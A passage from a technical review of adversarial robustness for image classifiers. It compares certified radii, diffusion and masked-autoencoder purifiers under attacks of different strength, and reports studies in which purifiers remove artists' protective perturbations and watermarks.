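This is about 40 times the radius of 0.58 in the first example and eight times the largest radius in the table. Even with σ = 1.0, certifying it would require the classifier to misclassify fewer than about one in 10¹³⁰ noisy copies, a rate too low to confirm by sampling.

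The certificate doesn't cover perturbations outside the radius, which may or may not fool the classifier. But a denoiser trained on white noise is unlikely to help much against a broad pattern, even if the defence adds white noise first.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 56 pixels across by averaging 4 × 4 blocks divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, so the larger picture can contain four times as much noise and be equally legible. The certified radius can therefore be four times as large. However, the L2 size of a 16-level pattern grows by the same factor, so higher resolution alone doesn't close the gap.

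Smaller images have a similar problem. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly allow changes of 8 levels at every pixel, or an L2 size of up to 1.74. Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracy only up to a radius of 1.0, where it is at most 35.5%. The evidence for defences against larger perturbations therefore comes from testing them with attacks.

### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known diffusion purifier, DiffPure, in 2022 and reported strong robustness against existing attacks. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the input image. A diffusion model, usually a U-Net, then removes the noise over many steps, with a little fresh noise added between them, and the classifier labels the result. The many steps produce a sharp image with details filled in by the model, rather than the average that a single step produces.

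The added noise is meant to hide the perturbation, but it does so only at the level of individual pixels. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is eight times as large at each pixel as a perturbation of 8 levels. Along the perturbation's own direction, however, the perturbation has a length of up to 1.74, which is seven times the typical size of the noise in that direction. The purifier therefore works only if the denoiser removes the perturbation along with the noise. Adding more noise helps, but it also erases more of the picture, and the model may then restore the wrong object.

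DiffPure is difficult to attack properly because the gradient has to pass back through many denoising steps, which requires a lot of memory. Attackers can save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. The purifier is also random, so attackers have to average the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation.

Early tests often fell short on one of these points. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites three later studies which found that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers, mainly because it fails to get useful gradients from them. The table shows how much DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack. Every attack is allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

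| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square attack, no knowledge of the purifier | 89.2% |
| Approximate gradient, averaged over 20 runs | 78.5% |
| Exact gradient, 200 steps, averaged over 20 runs | 42.2% |
| Purifier's random choices known in advance | 16.8% and 5.0% |

The first three figures come from Dou and colleagues. The approximate gradient is computed as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, the shortcut that Athalye and Carlini had used against Pixel Deflection. Accuracy was 36 percentage points lower with the exact gradient, although that test used a larger classifier. When the perturbation was instead limited to an L2 norm of 1, accuracy under the exact-gradient attack was 60.8%.

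The last row comes from a 2025 study by Yiming Liu and colleagues, as reported in *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026). The two figures are for two ways of running the denoising steps. In this test the attacker knows the random number generator and its seed, so purification becomes a fixed function. A real attacker would rarely know these, but the test helps separate the protection that comes from randomness from the protection that comes from removing the perturbation. If accuracy falls from 42% to 17% or less when the attacker can predict the noise, much of the earlier protection came from unpredictability, and the denoiser was removing less of the perturbation than it seemed. This is compatible with the shrinkage Yuezhang and Wei measured for diffusion purifiers, because an attacker needs only one direction that shrinks little.

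Researchers also disagree about how the 42.2% for DiffPure was obtained. Hoang and colleagues list it under an approximate gradient, while Dou and colleagues describe the attack as using exact gradients. The second description is more plausible, since DiffPure kept 78.5% accuracy when Dou and colleagues tested it with an approximate gradient.

Diffusion purifiers have an advantage over networks trained on attacks because their training uses no attacks and so favours no particular kind of perturbation, but they are slow. With batches of 32 images, DiffPure took 12 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 82 seconds on ImageNet in tests by Dou and colleagues, whereas Mandal's convolutional autoencoder took milliseconds per image.

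### A purifier without randomness

Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE, published in February 2026, to remain reliable when the attacker can predict everything it does. It looks for an image near the received one that a denoiser D would barely change. For each candidate x, it adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ, denoises the result, and measures how far the output is from x. With an average over several samples of noise, the quantity to minimise is

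e(x) = average of ‖x − D(x + n)‖² / σ²

PurSAMERE follows the gradient of this error to change the image.

For an ideal denoiser and small σ, the Miyasawa-Tweedie formula leads to

e(x) ≈ d + σ² ‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² tr(∇s(x))

where d is the number of pixel values and s is the score, the gradient of the log-density of images. The first term is constant. The second is smallest where the density is level, as it is at a peak but also at the bottom of a valley. The third sums the curvature of the log-density over all directions, which is negative at a peak, so it favours peaks over valleys. Minimising the error therefore tends to move an image towards a nearby peak, where images are typical and a classifier is more likely to be right.

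Inaccuracies in a learned denoiser can create false minima in the reconstruction error. Before each step, PurSAMERE moves the candidate image a short distance in the direction that increases this error most and calculates the gradient there, which makes it less likely to settle in a narrow minimum. It uses the same noise samples every time, so the same input always produces the same output. Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on purified images.

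The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three limits on the L2 distance the purifier may move an image. Both attacks take 20 steps and may change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Purifier's limit | Clean images | Unaware attack | White-box attack, approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The largest limit lowers accuracy under the unaware attack but raises it by 21 percentage points under the white-box attack. A developer who tested only with the unaware attack would choose the least robust setting.

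Hoang and colleagues compare the 69.1% with 39.2% for the best diffusion purifier in Liu and colleagues' tests. The comparison is fair only if both attacks were equally strong. Hoang and colleagues used the approximate gradient, which is most accurate when the purifier changes its input little. PurSAMERE can move an image by an L2 distance of 3, almost twice the maximum perturbation size. Running the attack for 200 steps lowered accuracy only to 67.9% on a sample of 1,000 images, but extra steps wouldn't help if the gradient pointed in the wrong direction.

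### Masked autoencoders as purifiers

AMRM-Pure (Dou and colleagues, July 2026) also changes the image until a reconstruction network reconstructs it well. The network is a masked autoencoder, a transformer that divides an image into patches, hides some and reconstructs them from the rest. The denoising autoencoder of 2008 learned in a similar way.

The transformer fills in a hidden patch by assigning a weight to every visible patch. For a clean picture of a roll of tape, it relied on patches that looked similar to the hidden one. After an attack, it gave high weight to distant, unrelated patches, and the reconstruction became much worse. Dou and colleagues found that even faint perturbations changed these weights sharply, and that the reconstruction error rose with them.

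The purifier therefore lowers the reconstruction error L by repeatedly applying

x ← x − λ · sign(∇L(x))

where λ is the step size. This is almost the fast gradient sign method in reverse, except that the loss belongs to the autoencoder and not to the classifier. One version uses a plain masked autoencoder, and another uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from masked images. Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned both with the classifier's loss.

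The results for CIFAR-10 again depend heavily on the attack. Each attack may change every pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Attack | Plain masked autoencoder | MaskDiT | MaskDiT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Square attack, no knowledge of the purifier | 78.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Approximate gradient, averaged over 20 runs | 78.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| AutoAttack with full gradients | 40.7% | 65.0% | 75.8% |
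| Exact gradient, 200 steps, averaged over 20 runs | 40.5% | 50.6% | 62.1% |

The fine-tuned MaskDiT is the best purifier in every row, but its measured robustness varies by as much as 31 percentage points depending on the attack. The plain masked autoencoder loses 38 points when the attack uses the exact gradient instead of the approximate one. These differences suggest caution about PurSAMERE's 69.1%, which can't be compared directly with the 62.1% here because Hoang and colleagues used an approximate gradient.

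Dou and colleagues report that their purifier beats adversarial training, with 75.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 63.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison. But they explain that AutoAttack is too weak against diffusion-based purifiers. Under the stronger attack, the purifier's 62.1% is slightly below the classifier's score. The classifier used a million extra training images and is slightly less accurate than the purifier on clean images, at 91.1%. The two approaches are therefore close on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the adversarially trained classifier leads by 35.7% to 29.9% in the same comparison.

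Fine-tuning raised the purifier's accuracy under the strongest attack from 50.6% to 62.1%. The purifier also worked with classifiers that Dou and colleagues had not used in fine-tuning, reaching 58.4% with a larger network and 54.2% with ResNet-50. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, it reached 36.9% under the exact attack, compared with 30.2% for DiffPure.

### Removing perturbations that protect images

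Artists and other image owners sometimes add small perturbations to their own images. Some are meant to stop image generators from copying a style or manipulating a face. Others are watermarks that help the owner recognise or trace a picture. A purifier can remove these protections.

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models...*, general-purpose models removed many of these perturbations without any adaptation to the protection.

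 Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), who carried out that study, measured four protections before and after removal.

| Protection | Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Faces that a generator reproduces recognisably | 0% | 77.8% |
| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| SIREN, for tracing training images | Generated images traced | 100% | 1.6% |
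| VINE, a low-frequency watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

VINE held up best, which fits the calculation that denoisers pass low frequencies almost unchanged. But slight cropping destroyed its pattern, which was concentrated near the edges of the picture. UnGANable was weak even against simple smoothing, which made 63% of the faces recognisable again, compared with 48% for DiffPure.

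Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had similar results in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, which tested six protections against AI editing on 2,100 editing tasks. They used PSNR to measure how closely each edited picture matched the same edit of the unprotected original. Purification raised it from 13.8–16.0 decibels to 17.5–19.4, and they conclude that it largely erases the protection. Some damage remained, however, as edits of unprotected pictures that had only been compressed scored 22.2 decibels.

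*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined four methods meant to stop a generator from learning a person's face. One of them, Anti-DreamBooth, reduced the similarity between generated and real faces from 0.69 to 0.40, but DiffPure raised it back to 0.61. These figures are for one person and one type of picture, though the paper reports the same trend for others. Another method concentrated its perturbation at high frequencies. Traces of its pattern were harder to remove, the opposite of what one would expect from the Wiener filter, but it gave little protection even before purification.

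### Whether the remover wins by acting last

Purifiers seem to work much better against artists' protective perturbations than in front of a classifier, possibly because of the order of events. An adaptive attacker studies the purifier before choosing a perturbation, whereas an artist has to choose one before publishing the picture. A remover can then use any tool, including one developed later. Zhao and colleagues emphasise this imbalance and note that protectors usually optimise the perturbation against one model, and that its effect often doesn't transfer to others. Most protections therefore resemble attacks by someone unaware of the purifier, and purifiers handle those fairly well.

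The order does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a protector who knew the removal model in advance still did not do as well as an adaptive attacker. Pleimling and colleagues included their removal model in the process that computes the perturbation. For UnGANable, they used 17 pictures from which they had already removed the protection, and the new perturbations survived on only about three of them (17%). For SIREN, removal still reduced the tracing rate from 99% to zero.

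These results suggest that the remover has advantages besides acting last, but the evidence is weak. In the UnGANable test, the optimisation stopped improving after four iterations. The search may therefore have missed a strong perturbation, much as attacks with approximate gradients had failed against diffusion purifiers. The remover may also have an easier task than a purifier in front of a classifier. It can redraw fine detail freely as long as the picture remains usable, whereas a small error left by a purifier can change a classifier's answer.

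A stronger test would compute perturbations using exact gradients through the removal model, which would show whether a protector can defeat a known model. Trying the same perturbations on different removal models would then show how much of that protection survives when the remover chooses another model after publication.
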